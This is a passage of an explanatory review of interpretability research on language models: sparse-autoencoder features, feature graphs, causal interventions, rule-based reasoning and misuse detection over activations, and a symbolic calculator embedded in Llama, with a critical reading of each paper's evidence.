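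| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding on test questions | 23.8% | 100% |
| Binding on new phrasings | 16.5% | 91.2% |
| Successful swaps | 4.0% | 84.7% |

In the test of new phrasings, the SAE might be trained on "Where did Thomas Heath Stafford go to college?" and tested on "What is Thomas Heath Stafford's alma mater?" GPT-2 answered only 80.9% of the rephrased questions correctly, so the slots identified the relation more often than the model answered correctly.

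The perfect binding at layer 6 is less surprising given that L_align trains the slots to classify six types of question. Like an accurate probe, the slots show that the hidden state contains the relation. The swaps are better evidence because they test whether changing the relation changes GPT-2's answer. In one example, GPT-2 first answered a question about a birth date with "24, March, 1964". After the researchers added the "university" direction, it answered "Wesleyan University", which was correct for that person. The direction was the same for everyone, so GPT-2 must have used other information about the person to give the right university.

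The 84.7% is for a strength of α = 2, the best of the 12 strengths tried. Success was 54% at α = 1 and 23% at α = 10. At α = 2, three quarters of the failures were still answers of the right type, such as the wrong university. (The paper also mentions a rate of 94.8%, but its results tables give 84.7%.)

Removing parts of the loss showed that a slot's activity can indicate the relation without its direction controlling the answer, and that the reverse can also happen. Without L_⊥, binding on new phrasings was 69%, but at most 5% of swaps worked. Without L_val, binding fell almost to chance, but 72% of swaps worked at α = 100.

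The gap was also large on questions with two steps, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" For these, Yang and colleagues used 20 relations and 100,000 ordinary features. The slots identified the relation at both steps every time, but only 7.9% of swaps succeeded, compared with less than 3% for an ordinary SAE. The researchers think the second answer depends on information from many token positions, while the swap changes only one. With 91 relations from Freebase, a large knowledge graph, binding was 95.6%, but 75.7% on new phrasings and people. They did not report swaps for this larger set.

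The SAE sits beside GPT-2 and only reads its hidden states, so GPT-2's ordinary answers do not pass through the slots. The one-to-one match between slots and relations comes from the SAE's labelled training, so it does not show that GPT-2 already had six separate variables. The swaps do show that GPT-2's hidden state contains directions that control which fact it retrieves. However, the setting was favourable because the researchers had trained GPT-2 on the same six relations.

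The ontology's role here is also small, because the loss uses it only as a list of names. No term in the loss expresses even a simple constraint, such as that a birth city must be a city. Applying such rules to features requires additional methods.

### Decoding facts layer by layer

A slot for "university" shows which relation a question is about, but not which facts the model has retrieved. Bronzini and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling LLMs*, tried to extract the facts themselves. They gave a language model a claim to judge as true or false, took hidden states from one layer, and patched them into a separate run of the same model. In that run, the model wrote out the information as simple logical statements, such as capital_of(Austin, Texas), which is one edge of a knowledge graph. They repeated this at each layer to get a graph that changed as the model processed the claim. Information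 about individual words tended to give way to facts related to the claim.

An edge in this graph is a readable statement about the world, but it may not come from the hidden state. If the hidden state contained only "Dallas", the model might add from its training, during the second run, that Dallas is in Texas. Even a fact that was present in the first run need not have influenced the verdict. Testing that would require changing the fact in the first run and checking whether the verdict changes.

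### Choosing the features for a biology graph

We can also treat the features as the nodes of a graph and look for connections between them. An edge from "lungs" to "oxygen" might mean only that the two features are often active in the same sentences (co-occurrence). It might also mean that a fitted statistical model uses one to predict the other (a learned dependency), or that switching off "lungs" inside the network weakens "oxygen" (an effect shown by intervention). Only the last would directly show that "lungs" influences "oxygen" in the network.

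In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built two kinds of graph from the features active while a language model read a biology textbook. They used public SAEs with about 65,000 features each, for layers 20 and 21 of a Gemma model. A single sentence can activate thousands of these features, many of which respond to punctuation or formatting, so the researchers first had to decide which ones to keep.

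They dropped features that were rarely active in the biology book. They ranked the rest mainly by how much more active each feature was in that book than in textbooks on world history and geology, and by how strongly its activity was concentrated in particular subchapters. An automated judge then reviewed the top 30,000, given a description of each feature, sentences from the biology book and the comparison books, and the titles of the relevant chapters. It kept a feature if the described concept was visible in the sentences, belonged to biology and was distinctive of it.

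### Counting features that occur together

The first graph connects features from the same layer. A feature counts as present in a sentence if its highest activation on any token exceeds a threshold set for that feature. The weight of the edge between features a and b is

J_ab = C_ab / (C_aa + C_bb − C_ab)

where C_ab is the number of sentences in which both are present, and C_aa and C_bb are the numbers for each feature separately. If "lungs" is present in 40 sentences, "oxygen" in 60, and both in 20, the weight is 20/(40 + 60 − 20) = 0.25. The denominator reduces the weight of features that are present almost everywhere. Each feature keeps only its strongest connections. The researchers made similar graphs for paragraphs, subchapters and chapters, counting a feature as present in a longer passage if it was present in any of its sentences.

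These edges record only co-occurrence. If a textbook often discusses lungs and oxygen together, their features will be connected even if neither feature affects the other in the model.

### Linking two layers with a transcoder

The second graph has directed edges from features in layer 20 to features in layer 21. To find them, Winnicki and colleagues used a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict part of a network's computation instead of rebuilding its own input. The substitute network through which Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude's addition was also built from transcoders. Here, the transcoder reads the hidden state x at layer 20 and predicts the update that leads to layer 21:

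t = ReLU(Rx), Δx = Wt

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so t is a list of units of which few are active. Each unit k reads along one direction, r_k, and writes along another, w_k. These directions have no names, but the SAEs on either side provide named features to compare them with. For an edge from feature a to feature b through unit k, the evidence at one token is

E = g_a × (d_a · r_k)⁺ × t_k × (e_b · w_k)⁺ × g_b

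The factors g_a and g_b are 1 if the features are active and 0 otherwise. The first bracket measures how well d_a, the direction of a in the layer-20 SAE, matches what the unit reads. The second measures how well the unit's output matches e_b, the direction that the layer-21 SAE uses to detect b. The plus sign sets negative values to zero.

Suppose both features are active, the two matches are 0.5 and 0.3, and the unit's activation is 4. The evidence is then 0.5 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.6. If another unit contributes 0.2, the total at this token is 0.8. The edge's weight for a sentence is this evidence summed over all units and all tokens in the sentence. The graph can still be too dense to read, so the researchers merge groups of similar features into single nodes, except where this would hide an active connection within a group.

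This is stronger evidence than co-occurrence because an edge requires a possible route from one feature to the other. However, the edge is a learned dependency, not an effect shown by intervention. If feature b was already present in layer 20 and simply carried over, the formula would still give the edge a high weight as long as an active unit also wrote towards b. The formula also ignores negative effects, including units that push b down. A direct test would be to remove a from layer 20, run the next layer, and measure how much b falls. The researchers say their edges are not a literal claim about causal structure in the model, and they plan to try methods that trace each feature's contribution more directly.

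### Labelling edges and recovering the textbook's chapters

The researchers then label the edges automatically. For a co-occurrence edge, the system collects sentences in which both features are active and sentences in which only one is. It checks that the sentences contain both concepts, then proposes a short phrase for the relation between them. It rejects phrases that are too general or merely repeat the feature names. For a transcoder edge, it chooses the sentences where the evidence E is highest, and the phrase must describe a direction.

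A feature described as "yellow" had an edge to one for national parks, and most of the sentences that activated both were about Yellowstone. Without those sentences, one might have invented a relation between parks and a colour. But a label based on sentences describes the textbook's content. If many sentences state that lungs supply the blood with oxygen, the edge may be labelled "supplies" even if the model's computation contains no such relation. Winnicki and colleagues give examples of the labels but no accuracy score.

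Their main quantitative test was whether the graphs reflected the book's structure. In the sentence graph, 87% of the edge weight connected features associated with the same chapter. The four parts of the chapter on the respiratory system also occupied overlapping but different regions of the graph. In the graph based on whole chapters, only 23% of the edge weight connected features from the same chapter, probably because a chapter is long enough to contain many loosely related features.

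This is weak evidence that the graph shows how the model organises biology, because the filtering had already used information about the chapters. The ranking favoured features concentrated in particular subchapters, and the judge saw chapter titles. Features concentrated in the same part of a book are likely to appear in the same sentences, so some clustering by chapter is expected. The researchers acknowledge using chapter statistics in the filtering, but stress that they did not use the chapter labels to arrange the graph. A graph of ordinary words from the book would be a useful comparison, since words such as "alveoli" also cluster by chapter and involve no language model.

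### Learning a directed graph from 64 features

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, make a stronger claim by calling their edges causal. They used 300 prompts from each of three collections of reasoning questions, and averaged the hidden states from layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers over all the tokens of each prompt. An SAE then represented each average with 13 of its 256 features. For each collection, they learned a graph from the 64 features that were active most often.

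The data form a table C with one row per prompt and one column per feature. The method looks for a matrix of edge weights W that predicts each feature from the others, so that C is close to CW. It minimises

‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W), with h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64

The first term measures the prediction error, the second favours graphs with few edges, and the third penalises cycles. W∘W is W with every entry squared, and the entries of its powers correspond to paths of two, three or more edges. A path that returns to its starting point adds to the trace, tr, so h is zero only if the graph has no cycles. For two features that predict each other with weights of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.06, and removing either edge reduces it to 0. The resulting graphs had 226 to 260 edges, about 6% of the possible ones.

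Each directed edge is a learned dependency. It cannot be a direct effect of one feature on another in GPT-2, because all the features come from layer 12, and hidden states in one layer can influence only later layers. Two of these features may instead be related because they have a common cause in layer 11 or below. The method has to choose directions because it rules out cycles, but this does not make the directions correct.

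### The Causal Fidelity Score

To test the graph, Meherab and colleagues set a feature i to zero and calculated the average change, Δᵢ, in the features its edges point to. They did this for 20 features with many outgoing edges and 20 chosen at random. The Causal Fidelity Score is the average of

min( Δ_chosen / max(Δ_random, 0.001), 10 )

over the 20 pairs. A score of 1 means that the chosen features had no more effect than random ones.

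| How the features were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing edges in the graph | 5.65 |
| Highest variance | 3.38 |
| Highest activation | 2.48 |
| At random | 1.03 |

The formula for Δ uses only the fitted matrix, so these are not results from interventions on GPT-2, although they look like them. Since the matrix predicts each feature as a weighted sum of others, setting feature i to zero changes the prediction for feature j by cᵢWᵢⱼ. Suppose a feature's activations add up to 40 over all prompts, and its two outgoing edges have weights of 0.3 and 0.1. The changes are then 12 and 4, and Δ is 8. We can calculate this without running GPT-2, so the score does not test whether GPT-2 would respond in the same way.

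The comparison also favours the graph. The graph-based ranking chooses features by their outgoing edges, and effects are then measured along those same edges, which the other two rankings do not use. Many of the randomly chosen features have no outgoing edges, so their Δ is zero and the ratio reaches the maximum of 10. If this happened in half of the pairs, those pairs alone would add 5 to the score. The researchers mention the problem and suggest choosing random features only from those with at least one outgoing edge. They regard the reported scores as a lower bound because the ratios are capped at 10, but that does not follow if the uncapped ratios are large only because their denominators are close to zero.

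The nodes do not have human names either, only labels such as C18 and C40. A graph like this could suggest which features to investigate. Showing that an edge is causal would require changing a feature in GPT-2 itself and measuring the effect on a feature in a later layer or on the model's answer.

### Combining a country with a relation

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) intervened on the language model Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with 16,384 features at every layer. The model answered questions that each combine a concept with a relation, such as China with "capital city".

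They constructed a graph for each prompt as follows:

1. At each layer, keep the five most active features at every token.
2. Connect two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text.
4. Treat each remaining group of connected features as a component.

When the researchers switched components off, usually only two or three had a large effect on the answer. The same components often reappeared in other prompts. For example, the main China component was the same in questions about China's capital and its currency.

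Without any change, the model gave Beijing as the capital of China with a probability of 97%. When the researchers switched off the "China" component, the most likely answers were still capitals, but of other countries: Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. When they switched off the "capital" component instead, the probability of Beijing fell to 6%, and "China" became slightly more likely than "Beijing". These results are good evidence that the model uses both components on ordinary questions.

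They then replaced one component with another by switching off the original and amplifying the new one's features. The country facts covered ten countries and three relations. A second task was translating English words into Spanish, French or German, and a third was changing verbs, for instance into the past tense.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
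| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The percentages are how often the model gave the answer for the new combination. For a question about China's currency, for example, the researchers switched off "China" and "currency" and amplified "Nigeria" and "language", and the model answered "English" with a probability of 96%. The questions had a different format from the prompts used to find the components, so the components did not depend on the original wording.

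The country results fit a small causal model with one variable for the country, another for the relation, and an answer that depends on both. If the two replacements succeeded or failed independently, we would expect both to work in 0.96 × 0.93 = 89% of cases, and the observed rate was 90%. The verb results fit much less well. No attempt to change the relation to "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" succeeded. This may be partly because many words can count as a synonym or antonym, so a component cannot simply promote a fixed set of answers.

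Deng and colleagues found the components automatically but chose which ones to use partly by hand. For country facts, they picked components whose removal changed the answer in a way that made sense, such as from one capital to another. For the other tasks they merged several components, and for verbs they used different components for each prompt. The success rates therefore show what is possible with careful selection. Feature descriptions helped little with the choice. None of the components found for Spain had a feature whose description mentioned Spain.

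The graph also mattered less than the success rates might suggest. The researchers changed both the concept and the relation successfully in 75% of the country questions when they used only the most influential feature for each, compared with 90% when they used whole components of grouped features.

In this graph, "capital of" is a group of nodes, whereas in an ordinary knowledge graph it would be an edge between Beijing and China. The edges here only record that two features in neighbouring layers were active on the same tokens. Many of them may connect two versions of the same feature, since hidden states carry information from one layer to the next. The interventions acted on whole components, so they support the claim that those components affect the answer but do not test individual edges. To test an edge, one could switch off a China feature in one layer and measure whether the connected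 feature in the next layer weakens.

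## Applying logical rules to a model's activations

*ActivationReasoning* (Helff, Härle and colleagues, 2025) adds rules for drawing conclusions from the concepts in a language model's activations. A graph of features has no such rules, though it can show that "China" and "capital" both affect an answer. ActivationReasoning treats concepts found with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as statements that are either true or false, and passes them to a logic engine, a conventional program that applies rules written by a person. It can then steer the language model towards the engine's conclusion.

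### Finding the features for a concept

The researchers used public SAEs for two models. The Llama-3.1-8B SAE has about 262,000 features and takes the hidden states after layer 23 as input. The Gemma-2-9B SAE has about 131,000 features and takes the hidden states after layer 20.

To find a concept such as "Bridge", one needs text in which someone has marked the tokens that refer to bridges. The system compares each feature's average activation on those tokens with its average on all the others. It can then represent the concept in one of three ways:

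- **Single feature:** the feature with the largest difference between the two averages.
- **Weighted set:** several features with large differences. If three features have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and activations of 4, 2 and 0, the concept's activation is 2.6.
- **Decision tree:** a short series of checks on whether particular features exceed particular values, learned from the same labels. A tree for hate speech could look for slurs but make an exception for educational texts. A weighted set can't make exceptions, because its features only add evidence.

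A person can also choose a feature by hand if its meaning is clear.

### From activations to true or false

Each concept c has a threshold τ. The system chooses the value that maximises balanced accuracy on the labelled tokens:

½ (TPR(τ) + TNR(τ))

TPR is the share of bridge tokens whose activation reaches the threshold, and TNR is the share of other tokens whose activation stays below it. If TPR is 90% and TNR is 98%, balanced accuracy is their average, 94%. Always answering "no" would score 50%, however rare bridge tokens are.

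The system then subtracts the threshold from the activation a(c,t) at each token t, and replaces negative results with zero:

A_local[c,t] = max(a(c,t) − τ, 0)
A_global[c] = max(mean of a(c,t) over all tokens − τ, 0)

A concept counts as true if the result is positive. The local version suits concepts that a single word expresses. If "Bridge" has an activation of 5 at one token and 0 at the other 19, its average across all 20 is 0.25, which would probably miss the threshold. The global version suits concepts spread over a passage. Helff and colleagues' example is the sarcasm in a sentence about someone who says "Well, that went well" after a fourth failed selfie on the Golden Gate Bridge.

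### Deriving the Golden Gate Bridge

Suppose there are concepts for "Bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA", but none for the Golden Gate Bridge. A person can define it with a rule:

Bridge ∧ San Francisco ∧ USA → Golden Gate Bridge

The symbol ∧ means "and". With some invented activations, the selfie sentence might give:

| Concept | Highest activation | Threshold | Result | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
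| Bridge | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | yes |
| San Francisco | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | yes |
| USA | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | yes |

The engine works by forward chaining. It finds rules whose conditions are all true, adds their conclusions to the list of true statements, and repeats this until nothing new follows. If we include another rule, Golden Gate Bridge → Tourist attraction, the engine adds "Golden Gate Bridge" in the first round and "Tourist attraction" in the second. The third round adds nothing, so the engine stops. If the activation of "San Francisco" had been 1.4, just below its threshold, neither conclusion would have followed.

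A user can simply read off the conclusions, or the system can use them to steer the model. For a concept with a single SAE decoder direction d, the steering formula reduces to

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, so α sets the size of the change relative to that length. If the hidden state has a length of 50 and α is 0.4, the system adds a vector of length 20. For a concept with several features, it adds a weighted combination of their directions.

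### Three tests of reasoning

PrOntoQA tests deduction with made-up categories, so that knowledge of the world doesn't help. In one problem, the context includes, among many other statements: Alex is a lempus, each lempus is a vumpus, each vumpus is a shumpus, shumpuses are impuses, impuses are zumpuses, and each zumpus is not fast. The model has to judge whether "Alex is not fast" is true. The researchers used 500 problems to find the concepts and 2,000 others for each chain length (number of hops).

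They created Rail2Country themselves. Its context lists the colours of countries' flags, and the query describes a train whose cars have the colours of one flag. One version names the cars' colours, and the other uses similes, such as "like a tomato" for red. The system learned its colour concepts only from the version with named colours.

ProverQA's problems are worded more naturally and come in three levels of difficulty. In one problem, every cat that is a good tracker helps its owner, and Snuggles is a good tracker. The model must decide whether "Snuggles does not help her owner" is true, false or uncertain.

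This table gives the percentage of correct answers, with AR standing for ActivationReasoning:

| Model | PrOntoQA, 1 hop | PrOntoQA, 5 hops | Trains, named colours | Trains, similes | ProverQA, easy | ProverQA, medium | ProverQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 | 50.3 | 41.0 | 29.7 | 43.6 | 33.6 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with AR | 95.0 | 95.3 | 74.7 | 62.7 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 70.8 |
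| Gemma 2 9B | 48.5 | 47.9 | 35.3 | 25.7 | 39.4 | 29.8 | 25.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B with AR | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 91.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 96.2 | 62.1 | 68.3 | 33.3 | 74.8 | 58.8 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 66.4 | 82.7 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80.0 | 64.4 | 83.7 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 58.6 | 44.2 |

### What the scores measure

These comparisons are less impressive than they look because the systems did different tasks. The ordinary models received the context as text and had to find and combine the relevant statements themselves. For ActivationReasoning, the researchers had already encoded the context as rules in the logic engine, and the language model saw only the query. They had also hand-picked the SAE directions for "True" and "False" that steer the answer.

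The accuracy therefore depends on whether the system recognises the concepts in a short query, whether the logic engine can derive the answer, and whether steering makes the model give it. Llama's accuracy with ActivationReasoning was about the same for one hop and five because the engine carries out the deduction instead of the language model, and a correct engine is as reliable when applying five rules as when applying one.

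The researchers also gave an instruction-tuned model the same rules as text. It got only 50.6% of the five-hop questions right, so the improvement comes from having a program apply the rules, not from the tidier format. But a program can apply rules without access to the model's activations. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems, such as Logic-LM and LINC, in which a language model translates the whole problem into logic and a solver works out the answer. Comparing ActivationReasoning with one of these systems would show what, if anything, it gains by reading the query from activations.

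The language models in the comparison date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do much better. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, which is about as large as Llama-3.1-8B, scored close to the maximum on ProverQA. After extra training on writing proofs, it answered 92.6% of the hard problems correctly. Llama-3.1-8B answered 46.3% correctly across all difficulty levels, and 54.0% after the same training. Both models received the premises in logical notation as well as in sentences, so the test differed slightly. Still, a score of about 70% on the hard problems is no longer a reason to add a logic engine.

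Long chains of deduction are a better reason to apply logical rules. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on programs in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of facts and rules. The models were nearly perfect on short chains, but most were close to chance at depths beyond 10. The best, GPT-5.5, fell to 67% accuracy at depth 20. A Prolog interpreter solved even the largest programs in half a second. Depth was not the only difficulty, because the longest programs had a median length of 62,000 tokens. Stronger models have also come out since the study.

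### How much the steering matters

The logic engine's answer is useful only if the model gives it. On PrOntoQA with Gemma, this depended heavily on the steering strength:

| Steering strength α | Accuracy at 5 hops |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33.8% |
| 0.3 | 75.0% |
| 0.4 | 93.7% |
| 0.5 | 77.0% |
| 0.6 | 34.6% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so the lowest results suggest that the model often wrote something other than "True" or "False". Accuracy also depended on the number of features per concept. It was 93.7% with seven features but 58.6% with five. Helff and colleagues describe performance as stable across a broad range of settings, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Their description better fits two other settings, since automatic thresholds did as well as a manual one, and moving the SAE two layers earlier or later made little difference on the train task.

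One ProverQA configuration uses α = 10, which, according to the formula, adds a vector ten times as long as the hidden state. The later layers then receive mostly the direction for "True", "False" or "Uncertain" and little of what the model had computed at that position, so steering here is closer to supplying the answer than to helping the model reason.

### Following the inference and finding errors

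The system's main advantage is that one can inspect how the engine reached its conclusion. For the question about Alex, it applies the rules one after another:

Alex → lempus → vumpus → shumpus → impus → zumpus → not fast

Someone who thinks the conclusion is wrong can check each step. If the rule about zumpuses is mistaken, they can change "not fast" to "fast", and the engine will derive the opposite conclusion. They don't need to retrain the language model or the SAE.

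A reasoning model's written explanation doesn't offer the same assurance. Al-Negheimish and colleagues made some queries impossible to prove by altering one necessary fact. At the greatest depth, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 of these queries unprovable, but only 34 of its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact. Another 21 attributed the failure to facts that could be proved.

The engine's chain faithfully explains the engine's conclusion, but it does not describe how Llama would reach an answer by itself. Llama alone performed at chance on this task. Testing whether a model itself combines "Bridge" and "San Francisco" as the rule does would still require interchange interventions.

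Separating detection, logic and steering also makes errors easier to trace. In the train task, Gemma's detector recognised "like a banana" as yellow only 12% of the time, although it recognised "like a lemon" and "like a sunflower" every time. A wrong answer about a banana-coloured train may therefore come from the detector missing the concept. Adding examples or changing the features could correct this.

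Other errors clearly arose after colour detection. With named colours, the system detected every colour correctly for both models, but Llama's answers were right only 74.7% of the time, and Llama never gave the right answer for Austria. Gemma did well overall, but its accuracy for Germany fell from 100% without ActivationReasoning to 15% with it. The fault in these cases must lie in the rules or the steering. The rules printed in the paper list each flag's colours without their order, which would make the rules for France and the Netherlands identical. However, Llama was right for 100% of the French trains and 90% of the Dutch ones, so the experiments presumably used the order.

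A simpler method scored well above Llama with ActivationReasoning on this task. The instruction-tuned Llama wrote out its reasoning several times and took the most common answer, scoring 91.3% with named colours and 83.7% with similes. But it used about 11 million tokens, while ActivationReasoning used about 2,000 and took 0.37 seconds per question. That is about three and a half times as long as the plain model took, but far less than the DeepSeek reasoning model's 15 seconds.

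### Detecting unsafe text

The fourth test used BeaverTails, a collection of questions and responses labelled with 14 categories of harm. Helff and colleagues used about 3,700 examples to find the concepts and 3,000 to test them. Each rule classified one category of harm as unsafe, such as Terrorism → Unsafe. The test measured only whether the system detected unsafe text, not whether steering made the model's responses safer.

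| Balanced accuracy | All categories | Terrorism | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE feature | 57.9% | 52.2% | 52.9% | 50.7% |
| AR, single feature | 73.4% | 52.2% | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| AR, weighted set | 79.2% | 72.4% | 79.7% | 51.1% |
| AR, decision tree | 83.0% | 86.0% | 70.7% | 62.0% |

(Some of the gains printed in the paper do not match its accuracies, so this table gives only the accuracies.)

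The logical rules can explain very little of the improvement, because they only rename the categories. Most of it must come from better ways of choosing and combining features. The plain baseline used the most active feature for each category, while a decision tree is a classifier trained on labelled examples, so a probe trained on the same examples would be a more demanding comparison. The results show that harmful categories often need several features, and that no single kind of representation is best for all of them. Misinformation remained difficult with every method, probably because the SAE has no feature that matches it well.

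### Combining concepts in a rule

Rules can do more for safety when they combine concepts. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, wrote rules over 23 concepts, including "making a threat", "taxation" and "payment tools". Their rule for phishing, in which messages trick people into revealing information or clicking a dangerous link, is:

Creating content ∧ (Telling someone to click ∨ Telling someone to provide something ∨ Personal information)

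The symbol ∨ means "or". None of these concepts is harmful by itself. A company can change the combination without retraining anything, but adding a new concept requires new examples and training.

GAVEL detects the concepts with a small network trained on the outputs of attention layers, rather than with SAE features. To get training data for a concept such as threats, the researchers had the language model revise short threatening texts while "thinking about" making threats, and recorded its activations.

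GAVEL was tested with Mistral-7B on nine kinds of misuse, using harmful conversations and harmless ones on similar topics. Its average balanced accuracy was 96%, with almost no false alarms. A classifier trained to recognise the same kinds of misuse directly from activations scored 92%, with false alarms on 7% of the harmless conversations. This comparison is better evidence for rules than the BeaverTails results, because both systems learned from activations and the main difference was that GAVEL broke misuse down into smaller concepts. The comparison is still imperfect because the two systems also learned from different examples.

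GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations. GAVEL also raised false alarms on 8.8% of ordinary conversations from one public collection and 0.8% from another. The higher rate would be a nuisance in a widely used chatbot.

### Limits of ActivationReasoning

Helff and colleagues note that their system inherits the faults of its SAE, whose features can respond to several concepts or miss abstract ones. People must still write the rules, or at least check them, and choose in advance whether each concept should use a single feature, a weighted set or a tree. The researchers suggest that language models could propose rules to test against data. They have not tested the system on open-ended questions, long contexts or tasks that need a lot of knowledge.

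The logic is also purely deductive, and each statement is either true or false. If the threshold for "Bridge" is 2, activations of 1.9 and 0 have the same effect on the conclusion, although the first is much better evidence of a bridge. Helff and colleagues suggest an engine that reasons with probabilities instead.

Detecting several concepts does not show how they are related, and using probabilities would not solve this problem. The sentence "She left San Francisco, USA, and crossed a bridge in Paris" meets all the conditions of the Golden Gate rule. A better rule would require the bridge to be in San Francisco, but the system would then have to detect that relation in the hidden states as well as the two concepts.

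## Running symbolic calculations inside a language model

ActivationReasoning can confuse a bridge in Paris with one in San Francisco because it detects which concepts are present but not which belong together. A vector symbolic algebra is a set of operations for recording, in a single vector, both the concepts and which of them belong together. *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations* (Dhanraj and Eliasmith, 2025) uses one to put a calculator inside Llama 3.1 8B. The system reads two numbers and an operation from the hidden state, computes the answer in Python, and writes it back before the forward pass continues.

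### Storing structured data in one vector

The algebra has three basic operations. Bundling adds vectors together to represent a set. Binding associates one vector with another, such as a place with the name of a city. Similarity, computed as a dot product, measures how well a vector matches a known one.

Binding works by circular convolution:

(x ⊛ y)ₖ = Σⱼ xⱼ y₍ₖ₋ⱼ₎

Positions run from 0 to d − 1 and wrap around, so position −1 is the last one. If x is (0, 1, 0, 0), every entry of y moves one place to the right:

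(0, 1, 0, 0) ⊛ (a, b, c, d) = (d, a, b, c)

To undo a binding, we bind again with an approximate inverse, which keeps the first entry of x and reverses the order of the rest. The inverse of (0, 1, 0, 0) is (0, 0, 0, 1). It moves everything three places to the right, which is the same as one place to the left:

(0, 0, 0, 1) ⊛ (d, a, b, c) = (a, b, c, d)

The recovery is exact here because x only moves entries around. For most vectors it is approximate.

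Adding several pairs together causes interference. Suppose "kind" is (0, 1, 0, 0), "bridge" is (1, 1, 0, 0), "place" is (0, 0, 1, 0) and "Paris" is (1, 0, 1, 0). Then

kind ⊛ bridge + place ⊛ Paris = (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 2, 0)

If we undo "kind", we get (1, 2, 0, 1), which is "bridge" plus a leftover of (0, 1, 0, 1) from the other pair. The result has a similarity of 3 to "bridge" and 1 to "Paris". If we undo "place", we get (2, 0, 1, 1), which has a similarity of 3 to "Paris" and 2 to "bridge". The correct answer, "Paris", is still the closer match, but by a smaller margin, and every further pair adds another leftover.

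Using vectors with more dimensions reduces this problem. Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions typically have a similarity of around 1/√d, which is 0.5 in four dimensions but only 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions that Dhanraj and Eliasmith use. A tensor product representation can avoid the interference altogether, but it keeps the product of every entry of one vector with every entry of the other, which is about 4.2 million numbers for vectors of this size. Circular convolution sums these products in groups and keeps only the 2,048 sums.

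The number 842 becomes

hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2

where each word and digit stands for a vector. The digits are related to one another, since 3 is 1 ⊛ 1 ⊛ 1, and binding any digit with 1 gives the next. The question "What is 842 mod 910?", which asks for the remainder when 842 is divided by 910, becomes

n₁ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2) + n₂ ⊛ (hundreds ⊛ 9 + tens ⊛ 1 + ones ⊛ 0) + type ⊛ modulo

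To read the hundreds digit of the second number, we undo n₂, then undo "hundreds", and compare the result with the vectors for the ten digits. The closest should be the vector for 9.

### From hidden state to answer

The calculator works as follows:

1. Llama reads the question, which comes after two solved examples of the same type. At layer 17 of 32, the system takes the hidden state at the last token.
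2. A linear encoder, which is essentially one large matrix, converts its 4,096 numbers into a vector of 2,048 numbers in the format above.
3. The system queries this vector for the problem type and the digits of both numbers.
4. It runs the Python function for that problem type. For 842 mod 910, the result is 842.
5. It encodes the result as a vector, which a linear decoder converts into a hidden state.
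6. It averages this with the original hidden state, h′ = 0.5h + 0.5h_decoder, and Llama carries on through the remaining layers.

The researchers chose layer 17 because the encoder's error was lowest there. This fits the experiments on months, in which Llama combined its two inputs in layer 18.

A linear encoder can be enough because binding is a linear operation when one of the two vectors is fixed, as "hundreds" and "n₁" are. *Integrating Symbolic Reasoning into Large Language Models* (Dhanraj, 2025), a master's thesis that describes the system in more detail, reports that the encoder misread between 0.5% and 1.2% of digits, depending on their place. Dhanraj concludes that Llama already represents the numbers and the operation separably. Like any accurate probe, the encoder shows that the information is present in Llama, but not that Llama binds digits to places by circular convolution,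 because the encoder learned that format from its training targets.

The decoder needs two rounds of training. In the first, it learns to reverse the encoder, turning the vector for a question back into Llama's hidden state. In use, however, it receives the vector for an answer. Later layers normally receive a representation of the question at this point, so an answer in the same form could disrupt their processing. The second round therefore fine-tunes the decoder to raise the probability that Llama assigns to the correct answer. The decoder thus learns to produce the result in a form that the later layers turn into the right output.

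The system should use its decoder only for the eight problem types it supports. It compares the problem type it has read with these eight and bypasses the decoder unless the highest similarity is above 0.8. One modulo question had a similarity of 1.03 to "modulo". A question about integer division, which has no rule, also matched "modulo" best, but at only 0.57. Questions about philosophy, history and five other non-mathematical subjects all scored below 0.8.

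### Results on ten kinds of problem

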